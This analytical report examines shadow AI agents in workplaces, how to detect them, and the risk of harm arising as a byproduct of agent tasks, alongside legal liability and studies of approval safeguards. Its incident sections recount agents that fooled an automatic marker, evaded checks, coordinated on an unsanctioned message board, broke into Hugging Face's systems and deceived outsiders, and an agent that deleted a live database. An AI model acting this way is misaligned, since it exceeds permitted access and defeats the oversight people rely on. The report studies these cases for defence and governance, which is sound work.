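Canale and Soulis argue that organisations find few of these artifacts, so the part of δ that comes from deliberate removal is close to zero. They cite Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026), which claims that most security programmes see roughly a third of their organisation's AI. According to Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026), that fraction comes from scans that found an average of 0.080 models and 0.241 AI components of all kinds per code repository. Models were thus a third of the components, but this matches the share security teams know about only if every team listed all its models and nothing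 else, which the scans did not test. The figure is not a detection rate for agents and does not provide an estimate of δ.

### Why behaviour does not identify an agent

An organisation has to find an artifact before it can deliberately remove it. A software inventory lists installed products, but a home-made agent may be a text file that the programming language Python runs, so the inventory shows only Python. Network logs may show an encrypted connection to a model provider without showing which program opened it. If the model runs on the laptop itself, there is no such connection to log.

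Some detection tools look for a single product. Ullrich (2026), in *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)*, points readers to scripts for finding OpenClaw, the agent from the Melbourne gym booking. Such scripts can work well, but each new agent needs a new one. Canale and Soulis had the same problem, because OpenClaw appeared after they had designed their catalogue of 39 tools.

On a test laptop, the commercial agent Claude Code left six kinds of evidence: the program itself, the commands it ran, its network connection, installation records, settings and a history of past use. A short home-made agent left only its network connection and the commands it ran.

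Agents are hard to identify by their behaviour. An agent typically stays connected to a remote service and runs commands between messages, but many ordinary programs do the same. Installing a software package often involves downloading files over an encrypted connection and running commands, and an administrator's maintenance script may do both all day. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, describes the behaviour of agents on computers as "indistinguishable from legitimate user activity".

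Canale and Soulis state the problem formally. They describe a running program *p* by two sets of features:

$$x(p)=(\beta(p),\iota(p))$$

β(*p*) is the program's behaviour, such as which other programs it starts and when it connects to the network. ι(*p*) is identity: the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are "behavioural twins" if β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). A detector *f* that uses only behaviour must give both the same result, *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm.

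Such twins are easy to make. A script that contacts a language model every few seconds and runs a command after each contact can be changed to contact a public index of software packages instead. It is then no longer an agent, but it still starts the same programs and connects at the same times.

Canale and Soulis call the formal statement trivial. It applies only to exact twins, and real agents may differ from ordinary automation in ways that a more refined detector could measure. For instance, a model's answer arrives in a stream of small pieces, and an agent's next command tends to follow the end of that stream. These features are also behaviour, so the argument does not rule out a behavioural detector that uses them. Canale and Soulis leave such a detector to future work.

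Identity alone is not enough either, because a chat program contacts the same model services without acting on the computer. Their detector therefore looks for a program that contacts a known model service and also starts a command shell or similar tool. It adds evidence from settings, installation records and past use, without reading prompts or the contents of files. (Whether the company should then block the agent or inform its user is a separate decision.)

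This solution depends on an up-to-date catalogue of services, which had 184 entries at the time of the test. The catalogue can become outdated when vendors change their products. For example, an earlier version produced a report of remains from a GitHub coding agent that was not installed, because another GitHub product had begun to use the same settings folder.

### Testing the detector

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one computer, the first author's work laptop. They wrote 12 synthetic agents that imitated the outward signs of an agent but got no answers from a commercial model. Most of them ran a harmless command at regular intervals and contacted a real model service with an invalid key, so the service rejected the request. The test also included nine benign programs and three AI components that were not agents, such as an MCP server running alone. Of the benign programs, three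 were exact lookalikes of synthetic agents, five were ordinary programming jobs, and one reproduced a situation likely to cause a false alarm.

They ran every test five times and compared their detector with three simpler methods. The first checked program names against a list. The second, a narrow behaviour rule, flagged any script-running program that had an encrypted connection and had started a command shell. The third, a broad behaviour rule, applied the same test to all programs. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the method flagged it in most of the five runs.

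| Method | Agents found (of 12) | AI components found (of 3) | Benign programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behaviour rule | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Broad behaviour rule | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour combined with identity | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three lookalikes and an ordinary package installation. The broad rule also flagged the code editor running on the laptop. The list of names found the commercial tools on the machine, but it could not have found any of the synthetic agents because they had no product name.

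The combined detector's perfect score overstates its reliability. For two of the 12 agents, it succeeded in only three of five runs. When Canale and Soulis repeated the test with administrator rights, it found 11 agents and missed one that connected only intermittently. They had also corrected the detector using the same programs. An early version had flagged one benign program and the next had missed four agents, so these five cases no longer show how it would perform on new programs. They ran every scan within seconds of the program's start, when the evidence was freshest.

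Nine benign programs are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if they were a random sample, zero false alarms in nine would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 34%. A useful detector needs a rate thousands of times lower. The test laptop typically had 352 processes running, so a fleet of 5,000 similar laptops would have 1.76 million running. If only one process in 10,000 caused a false alarm, each scan of the fleet would produce 176 false alarms.

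The behaviour rules raised false alarms on four of nine programs, but that rate is not realistic either, because Canale and Soulis built three of those programs to be indistinguishable from agents. The test shows that simple behaviour rules mistake lookalikes for agents and that knowing which service a program contacts can distinguish the two, but not how often either method would be wrong in an office.

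In a separate experiment, Canale and Soulis measured how often a scan catches an agent that is not always connected. They scanned one such agent 40 times at random intervals while it worked, and the detector reported it 15 times, or 38% (95% confidence interval 23% to 54%). If the detector scans every hour and the agent works for one hour a day, about one scan a day will coincide with its work. Over a five-day working week, five such scans, each with an independent 38% chance of detecting the agent, would raise the chance of finding it at least once to about 90%.

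That estimate applies to a service the detector can recognise from the connection alone. For some other services, the detector must also find the agent running a command at the same moment, and in the experiment only 4 of the 40 scans showed both signs. At that rate, the chance of finding the agent in a week falls to about 41%.

Some agents would go undetected however often the company scanned. The detector can miss agents that run very briefly, run in an isolated environment on the computer, or reach a model through a service missing from the catalogue. It cannot detect agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a laptop has no agent. CrowdStrike advertises a live inventory of every running and dormant agent across a company. Given what this detector misses, a buyer has reason to ask how CrowdStrike tested that claim.

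With administrator rights, the detector found two active background services that belonged to Anthropic's and OpenAI's desktop applications. Both run whether or not anyone is using the application, so an "active" result shows that part of a tool is running but does not show that an employee is giving it work.

### Counts from customers' machines

Figures for large numbers of computers come from security companies, whose software already runs on their customers' machines. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) covers only software developers, some at companies that had signed up early for its agent-security product. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) uses data from 222 companies, and a six-month update applies the same method to Cyberhaven's customers. dope.security's *MCP Servers Are the New Shadow IT* is based on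 traffic from 10,000 customer devices. CrowdStrike counted AI applications across its whole customer base.

| Source | What the software counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk | Developers with at least one MCP server | 50.8% |
| Virtualization Review, on Snyk's repository scans | Customer accounts with an agent framework or MCP server in their code | 33% of 3,044 |
| ITPro, on Salt Labs | Customer environments with MCP-related infrastructure | 22% in August 2026 |
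| Cyberhaven | Developers using a coding assistant | 49.5% in December 2025, 60.5% in May 2026, 55.5% in June |
| CrowdStrike | AI applications of any kind on customers' devices | More than 1,800 different ones, in nearly 160 million copies |
| dope.security | Web domains that serve MCP traffic | 56 |

The figures for MCP servers seem to conflict. If half of all developers had one, a company with ten developers would almost certainly have at least one, and the share of companies with one should be far above 22%. The share was also low in Snyk's own repository scans, which found MCP servers in the code of 742 of the 3,044 accounts (24%). A likely explanation is that developers install these servers on their own machines, which searches of the company's code or production systems don't cover. Snyk's sample of developers may also contain unusually keen users. If the first explanation is right,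 companies that search only their repositories will miss many of their MCP servers.

None of these counts separates approved tools from unapproved ones, so none of them measures shadow agents. A rise in the use of coding assistants could come entirely from licences that employers bought. CrowdStrike's 160 million copies include chat programs as well as agents, and one laptop can hold several. dope.security did find MCP servers that customers or outside enthusiasts had built, and says IT teams "almost certainly" don't know about them. The claim about IT teams is a guess, because the traffic shows only that the servers exist.

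More direct evidence comes from Bitdefender, another security company, whose telemetry showed in early 2026 that employees at its business customers had installed hundreds of OpenClaw agents on company machines. Bitdefender treats this as shadow AI, although some of those employers may have allowed it. The finding shows that such agents exist in companies, but without the number of machines Bitdefender examined, it doesn't show how common they are.

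The samples also include only companies that pay for security software, and Snyk's repository study includes only customers that had also completed a scan of their AI components. Such companies may control their staff's tools more strictly than others, or they may have bought the software because they use so much AI, so the direction of the bias is unknown. The first edition of the repository study found agent frameworks or MCP servers in 28.4% of just over 500 environments. The later figure of 33% comes from a much larger group, so part of the increase may reflect a change in who was sampled.

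Alarm counts are even harder to interpret. According to Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026), agents triggered CrowdStrike's detection leads at 2.5 times the rate of people in the first quarter of 2026. A lead flags activity for an analyst to examine more closely. An agent that searches files and runs commands for a harmless task can look like an intruder, which may explain part of the higher rate.

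Product lists also go out of date quickly. Cyberhaven recorded a 1,233% rise in Claude Desktop users between January and June 2026, while users of the ChatGPT desktop application fell by 33.2% and users of the Microsoft Copilot one fell by 81.8%. A company that searched in June for the desktop tools most popular in January could have seen a decline, although the total number of users across the three applications had risen by 43.2%.

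These trends measure how many people use agents, which is *A* in the growth model, but do not measure how many artifacts the agents leave behind. Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) comes closest to counting artifacts. It reports 4,524 different MCP server configurations among fewer than 10,000 developers, but this is a single snapshot and does not show whether a person or an agent set up each server. Estimating σ would require repeated inventories of the same machines, with a record of which program created each new item.

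The number of shadow agents would be easier to measure. Canale and Soulis propose informing the workforce, then running their detector silently on a pilot group of employees for a few weeks and reporting only totals. A company could compare those totals with its list of approved tools to get a minimum count of the unapproved agents on its laptops.

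## How the risk of a byproduct differs from that of designed behaviour

Most security practice developed to counter people who intend harm. Byproducts of AI agents can cause the same losses, such as deleted data or leaked files, but nobody plans them, so some familiar defences work less well against them and others work better.

### Whose intention counts

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) classifies the harm agents do by what the operator intended. A malicious operator deploys an agent to cause harm, for instance to run a romance scam on hundreds of people at once, while a benign operator deploys one for a legitimate task. In one example with a benign operator, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. The paper also counts harm from prompt injection as unintentional if the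 operator is benign, even though an attacker designed the injection.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of more than a thousand risks from published frameworks, instead labels an outcome intentional if it was expected from pursuing a goal and unintentional if it was unexpected. A third label covers risks whose source leaves this unclear. The repository also records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk.

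These schemes can classify the same event in opposite ways. The attack on Hugging Face was unintentional by Chocron and colleagues' test, because OpenAI did not want it. It looks like an intentional act by an AI system under the repository's definitions, because the agents were trying to get into Hugging Face's systems. The PocketOS deletion was unintentional under both schemes if the agent really mistook the live volume for a test copy.

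Designed behaviour can also cause harm without malice. Railway deliberately built a route that deleted storage volumes immediately, and it worked as planned when PocketOS's agent used it. The table therefore separates deliberate misuse from features that work as designed.

| | Byproduct | Deliberate misuse | Feature working as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | The agent, from what its task and access bring within reach | A person, who looks for something valuable or weakly protected | The developer, in advance |
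| How far people can foresee the harm | The general kind, but seldom the particular case | The usual motives and methods, but not the time or place | Largely, by studying and testing the design |
| Whether deterrence works | On the people responsible for the agent, hardly on the agent | On some attackers | On most companies |
| Whether copies of one model fail together | Often, if they meet similar conditions | If an attacker reuses a method that works | Yes, because every copy has the feature |
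| How people notice the harm | From its effects, since the access looks normal | From signs of intrusion, unless the attacker hides them | From complaints, tests and audits |
| Who answers for it | The operator, the developer or both, often after a dispute | The attacker, if anyone can find them | Whoever built the feature or chose to use it |

### Aim, foresight and deterrence

Suppose a company has 100 storage volumes, one of which holds irreplaceable records. An attacker who can delete only one volume will choose the one with those records. An agent that mistakes a random volume for scrap has a 1% chance of deleting it. A malicious act is therefore likely to do much more damage than a random mistake, but the attacker first has to gain access, whereas the agent may already have permission to delete.

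Attackers also adapt. Suppose there are ten equally likely routes to the records and the company closes eight. Accidents become 80% rarer, but an attacker uses one of the two remaining routes. A persistent agent falls somewhere between an accident and an attacker. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found in early July and resumed its tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet another way.

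The difference in aim also narrows as agents become more capable. According to OpenAI, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks. They chose it for its possible contents, as a thief might, although no one had directed them to it.

Designed behaviour is the easiest to foresee because somebody has specified it. Misuse is less predictable, but a bank knows that thieves want money and can plan for theft. With byproducts, people can usually foresee only the general kind of harm. A company can expect that an agent with permission to delete files will one day delete the wrong ones. It would have much more trouble predicting that an agent told to keep customers from leaving will start harassing them, because this depends on what the agent discovers while it works.

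A penalty deters only those who expect to suffer from it and change course to avoid it. The instructions in OpenAI's tests warned agents that they would fail if they used any method other than the specified one. Wijk and colleagues found that agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. The penalty gave them a reason to deceive the automatic marker.

Training could in principle partly replace deterrence by making penalised behaviour less common. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents increasingly probed files and systems outside their tasks during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. Fines and lawsuits can still influence the people who train and deploy agents, so it matters who is legally responsible.

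### Copies of one model

Human employees make different mistakes because they have different habits and experience, whereas copies of one model are much more alike. Wijk and colleagues describe two agents that each invented personal mailboxes on the unsanctioned message board, about five hours apart. The researchers believe the second agent had not seen the first one's idea. Mailboxes are harmless in themselves, but copies can also arrive at the same bad idea independently.

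Shared failures can make the worst month worse even if the average stays the same. Suppose 100 companies use one model, and each has a 1% chance of a serious data deletion in a given month. If the failures are independent, an average of one company a month is affected, and the chance that ten or more are affected in the same month is less than one in ten million. If instead there is a 1% chance each month of a shared fault, such as a bad update, that makes all 100 agents fail, the average is still one company a month, but all 100 lose data at once when the fault occurs. An insurer could easily cover the independent failures, but the shared one might bankrupt it.

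Misuse can also spread across copies of a model because the copies are similar. An attacker who finds a message that misleads one copy can send it to every company that uses the model. The similarity also makes repair easier, since a developer who corrects the model corrects all the copies it runs, whereas nobody can correct all criminals at once.

### Trusted access and late discovery

An outside attacker often leaves signs such as a login from an unfamiliar place. An agent that exceeds its task may use valid credentials on a machine it is supposed to use, so its harmful actions look much like its useful ones. Even when security staff notice something odd, they can easily attribute it to the agent's normal work.

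On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, so the activity looked authorised, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Hugging Face had no such explanation for the activity it saw, so it treated it as an intrusion and shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests only on 20 July.

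AISI also discovered its incident only about three days after the unsanctioned actions began. A malicious employee can also exploit trusted access, but usually has to hide both the act and the gain. An agent that has misunderstood its task may go unnoticed even if it hides nothing, because nobody is looking.

No agent alerted a person either. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classifier search their roughly 1,300 records, and it found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. Some of these reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to contact anyone. The search may have missed cases, but a company cannot count on one agent to report another unless it is told to.

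### Tracing an agent to its owner

When an agent harms a stranger, the evidence about who deployed it is split between the victim and the company that hosts the model. Chocron and colleagues explain that the victim can see the damage and the network traffic but not the account behind the agent. The company has logs linked to accounts but cannot easily tell which of its many sessions caused the damage. Investigators can combine both sets of evidence by hand for a single incident, but Chocron and colleagues expect agents to cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

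One proposed way to trace an agent is to plant a marker, or canary, in something it will read. For example, a support team might put an unusual reference code in a message to the agent. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, then asks the model company to search its logs for that code within a narrow period. A match identifies the session and the account. In tests with operators who did not try to evade it, this method found the right session almost every time.

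A malicious operator can remove the code by running incoming text through a program that rewrites it. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use features the agent needs for its work, such as a particular combination of subject and tone in a phone call. Removing them makes the agent worse at its job. Byproducts are easier to trace in this respect because a benign operator has no reason to filter anything. But a benign operator may not know that the agent has done harm, and so cannot come forward.

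The method covers only agents whose models run on another company's servers, and it requires the agent to keep reading. It therefore suits a campaign of harassing messages better than the cancelled gym booking in Melbourne, where one action did all the damage. It also identifies an account rather than an employer. If an employee runs a shadow agent through a personal subscription, the search leads only to that employee, and someone still has to find out whose work the agent was doing.

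### An expected-loss calculation

The effect of late discovery is easiest to see with numbers. All the inputs in this example are assumptions, not measurements.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Tasks per month, *N* | 10,000 |
| Share of tasks with overreach, *p* | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of overreach that is costly, *q* | 1 in 20 |
| Immediate cost of a costly event, *F* | $40,000 |
| Further cost for each month the damage continues, *g* | $20,000 |
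| Months until discovery, *D* | 0 for a listed agent, 6 for an unlisted one |

The expected monthly loss is

$$L = N\,p\,q\,(F + gD)$$

Agents overreach 10 times a month, and on average 0.5 of these events a month are costly. If all the agents are listed and staff discover the damage at once, each costly event costs $40,000, so the expected loss is 0.5 × $40,000 = $20,000 a month. If all the agents are unlisted, each costly event runs for six months and costs $160,000. The expected loss is then $80,000 a month, four times as much, although the agents behave no worse.

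Having only a few unlisted agents also raises a company's expected loss noticeably. If those agents do a tenth of the tasks, the expected loss is 0.9 × $20,000 + 0.1 × $80,000 = $26,000 a month, and their work accounts for about 31% of it.

Late discovery also makes the problem look smaller than it is. If all the agents are unlisted, an average of three costly events are running undiscovered at any time (0.5 a month for six months). Even with prompt discovery, a two-month trial has about a 37% chance of producing no costly event, so a trial without one is weak evidence that the risk is low.

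Some harm does not grow steadily over time. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, staff can restore a deleted file at any point in that period, but not afterwards. A leak may do most of its damage in the first hour, in which case late discovery adds less harm than the formula suggests.

Deliberate misuse can have the same expected loss but a very different pattern of losses. For example, if one attack succeeds every ten years and costs $2.4 million, the loss also averages $20,000 a month, but most years pass without any loss. The attack rate is also less stable, because it depends on what attackers expect to gain and how they respond to the company's defences.

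### The dispute over motive

People who agree on what the agents did in July 2026 use different terms for it. OpenAI and AISI call it a "byproduct", whereas the Loss of Control Observatory collects incidents under the heading "scheming".

One objection to the word "byproduct" is that it suggests an accident, whereas many of these agents recognised the rule they were breaking. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, pointed out that the models had been told to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the security researcher Alan Woodward said the system had done what it was asked and had "not gone rogue". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replied that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task, but he did not think the model had developed malicious goals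 of its own.

Calling the behaviour a byproduct implies that nobody asked for it and that it came from trying to finish the task. The reasoning records support the first claim, since OpenAI's instructions allowed only one method, and mostly support the second. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classifier examine 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, though they did not have time to check its answers closely. It found that 97 aimed to get information about the marker or access to it, and that this was the main aim of about 60. For roughly another 30, the main aim was to find solutions or other agents' records.

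But 21 of the 100 also mentioned helping their peers or the group. In one record that OpenAI published, an agent noted that its work had "diverged" from the original exercise to helping the swarm. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent approved it and set a six-minute deadline. Calling such agents' behaviour "a byproduct of the task" accurately describes how it began but leaves out how other agents changed its direction.

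Under Shaffer Shane and colleagues' definition, an agent is "scheming" only if it has a misaligned goal and conceals what it is doing from human oversight. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' goal was misaligned because they were trying to pass by fooling the marker, while OpenAI wanted to measure how well they could hack. The evidence that they hid their actions from people is weaker. They mostly tried to evade automatic checks, although some gave Hugging Face misleading descriptions of harmful changes.

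The AISI incident has the opposite pattern. The agent plainly deceived people by inventing supporters and editing its messages to look harmless, but those people were outsiders, not the staff overseeing the test, and the agent's final goal was the one AISI had set. Whether this counts as scheming depends on whether a "misaligned goal" includes a forbidden step towards a permitted end. The observatory avoids that question by using the looser category of "scheming-related" behaviour, so a case's inclusion in its collection does not establish that the agent had a hidden agenda.

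The charge that agents knowingly broke rules has the strongest support, at least in the Hugging Face case. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay written before OpenAI released the relevant evidence, asked whether the model "knew" that it was doing wrong. Records released later show that many agents did. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In samples of 10 to 30 records, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was a permitted part of the exercise.

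A few agents acted on their doubts. One refused to take part, and another carried on with the attack but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the group whether it should email a real researcher for access to data, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first agent complied. These exceptions suggest that the agents could limit their own behaviour but usually did not. However, an agent's written reasoning may not reflect why it acted, and it remains unclear what AISI's agents recognised.

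The term "byproduct" correctly describes where the behaviour came from, but not whether the agent recognised what it was doing. The PocketOS deletion may have been an unknowing byproduct, whereas the Hugging Face attack was largely a knowing one. An account of an incident needs to cover both the behaviour's origin and what the agent recognised, because a warning label on the live database might have stopped PocketOS's agent, but the agents at OpenAI had already read the rule, so another warning might not have stopped them.

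The choice of word also affects who gets the blame. "Scheming" and "rogue" draw attention to the model, while "byproduct" draws attention to the process around it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects talk of "rogue AI systems run amok" and blames OpenAI's management.

### Foreseeability in California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. This argument depends on OpenAI having been able to foresee the harm, whether or not the company or its models wanted it.

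OpenAI's timeline gives the state useful evidence. Agents were leaving one another messages in May, and an internal team noticed this late that month. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights on a shared system. Staff received an alert the next day but decided not to act on it. By 4 July, the agents' activity had caused an outage. OpenAI concedes some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

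Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, defended the testing, telling Scientific American that testing of this kind was "totally normal" and had gone on for years. Courts deciding negligence cases generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not its exact course. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of isolated agents would organise a joint attack, but an agent that had already broken through internal controls might well reach an outside system. California's claims, however, are for unfair competition and public nuisance, so the court may apply a different test.

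OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it weakens any claim that the danger was a surprise.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Bonta as calling the attack one of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these are cases in which, according to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would total only $200,000 per defendant if the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation.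 Bonta also seeks orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up related profits, and these could matter far more. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Since January 2026, a separate California statute, AB 316, has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that its agent chose the harmful step itself, though it can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

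### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also relies on foreseeability, but it regulates companies before harm occurs. It defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider, usually the company that develops a system, specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This includes careless as well as malicious use. For example, an employee might carelessly give an agent full access to a database when the instructions call for limited access.

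Most byproducts are not misuse in this sense, because the user gave the agent the kind of task it was sold for. The Act covers them separately, by requiring providers of high-risk systems to assess known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. These providers therefore cannot ignore byproducts just because customers used the system correctly.

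These duties do not cover most office agents. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but an ordinary coding agent usually falls outside the category, and a lost sales database is not in itself a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But the classification can change with the use. A company that turns a general-purpose agent into a tool for screening job applicants can take on the provider's duties. If a recruiter does this without telling anyone, the company may not know it has those duties.

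The duties are also not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products such as machinery.

### An employer and an agent it never approved

An employer cannot defend itself by saying that it never approved an agent. In many legal systems, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it has forbidden the method. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an English court held a bus company liable after a driver obstructed a rival's bus, because he was doing his job, even though the company had told its drivers not to obstruct other buses.

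By contrast, the UK Supreme Court decided in 2020 that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who had published colleagues' payroll data, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta, not his employer's business. Applied to agents, the two cases suggest that an employer may be more exposed to an accident than to sabotage. If an analyst's unapproved agent leaks customer records while compiling a sales report, the analyst's position resembles the bus driver's. An employee who uses an agent to publish the same records in revenge is acting as the auditor did.

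Neither case involved an AI agent, and courts may treat agents differently. The claimant must also identify a wrong for which the employer can be liable. Software cannot commit one itself, so the claimant would normally have to show that a person was careless, for instance by giving the agent far more access than it needed. If the analyst took every reasonable precaution, a claim on this basis may fail.

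The employer can also be liable for its own failures. European data-protection law requires companies to secure the personal data they control, and a company that did not know an agent was reading its customer database may struggle to show that the data was secure. The AI Act is less clear, because it places duties on a "deployer", meaning whoever uses a system under their own authority. A company could argue that an agent it did not know about was not under its authority, and a regulator could reply that the employee using the agent was under the company's authority.

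A company that approves an agent can negotiate with the vendor over who pays for damage the agent causes. If an employee has accepted a consumer product's standard terms, the employer may have to compensate the victim without a contract under which to recover the money.

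## Safeguards: what tests and field experience show

Companies use safeguards to prevent or limit the damage agents cause, but the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers have tested some on people or models. The evidence for others comes from incidents in which the safeguard was missing, and a few are supported by little more than an official recommendation.

### Rules that users write in advance

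A user can approve each of an agent's actions, let a second model review them, or write rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared these approaches in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day built around an airport trip. Eleven of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

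The first group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model had already approved eight routine actions, and participants decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote one rule for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule could allow these actions, forbid them, or make the assistant ask each time.

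| Who decided | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, on every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model first, then the user | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. It blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group that decided on every action, a statistically reliable difference. Its difference from the group with a model's help is not reliable after Yan corrects for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary work went ahead in every group. People who decided on every action blocked 5.9% of it, and those with a model's help blocked 3.1%. In the group with rules, those that forbade a category stopped 11 of 385 necessary actions (2.9%), and participants may have refused a few more when asked.

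The rules failed because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote. As a result, participants had to decide on 199 of the 245 instances of overreach themselves, and they approved 133. Rules that allowed a category let another 15 through, and rules that forbade one stopped 31. Gaps in the categories do not explain the weak result, since all seven cases of overreach fell inside the four categories. The five actions outside them were necessary, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations.

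Forbidding all four categories would have stopped all the overreach, but also six of the eleven necessary actions, because messaging a roommate and announcing one's travels to the public both count as sending information. Private information was the only category that could have been forbidden without blocking a necessary action, since no assigned task needed any. Only 10 of 35 people chose to forbid it, but they wrote their rules before seeing the day the rules would cover. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a particular recipient, but did not test them.

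People in the third group approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group, and the reason is less clear. The two rates cover different sets of decisions, because the third group saw only the actions that their rules sent back to them, but this explains little of the gap. Counting automatic blocks as refusals and automatic permissions as approvals lowers the third group's rate only to 60%.

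Some of this overreach was probably welcome. In the third group, 31 people had rules that made the assistant ask about calling the airport to confirm the flight. All of them said yes, as did 88% of the first group. Once a user has agreed to an action, it is no longer unauthorised in the ordinary sense, so the experiment measures how readily people extend an agent's task when it asks. No real money or data were at stake. But in 24 of the 56 cases where a participant had answered "never" to a similar example before the simulated day began, the participant later said yes.

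A working product would add errors when sorting tools into categories. Yan assigned each action's category by hand for the experiment, but also built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories so that a user's rules can apply to them. In a simulation of rules that forbade a category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% that it should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%.

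### Approval prompts

Coding agents have long relied on prompts that ask the user to approve a command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone does not show carelessness, since a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 concerned a dangerous command.

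Anthropic had testers review dangerous commands, and according to the developer site Hyrax, they blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is good evidence of what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

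Yan's first group did much better, blocking about 60% of the overreach. Its members answered only 18 prompts, written in plain language, about actions they could recognise as unrequested. The two tests differ in too many ways to tell which of these features helped, but a prompt that describes a consequence ("permanently delete an old work timesheet") is surely easier to judge than a line of code.

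Asking users about fewer of an agent's actions does not necessarily let more harm through. If the actions a system asks about include 80% of the dangerous ones, users need to catch 17% of the dangerous actions they are shown to match the 13.6% that testers caught overall (0.8 × 17% = 13.6%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session, before they tired.

Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste. Approving a plan can still fail to prevent byproducts. Several of the incidents began when an agent met an obstacle and improvised a step that a plan written beforehand would not have included.

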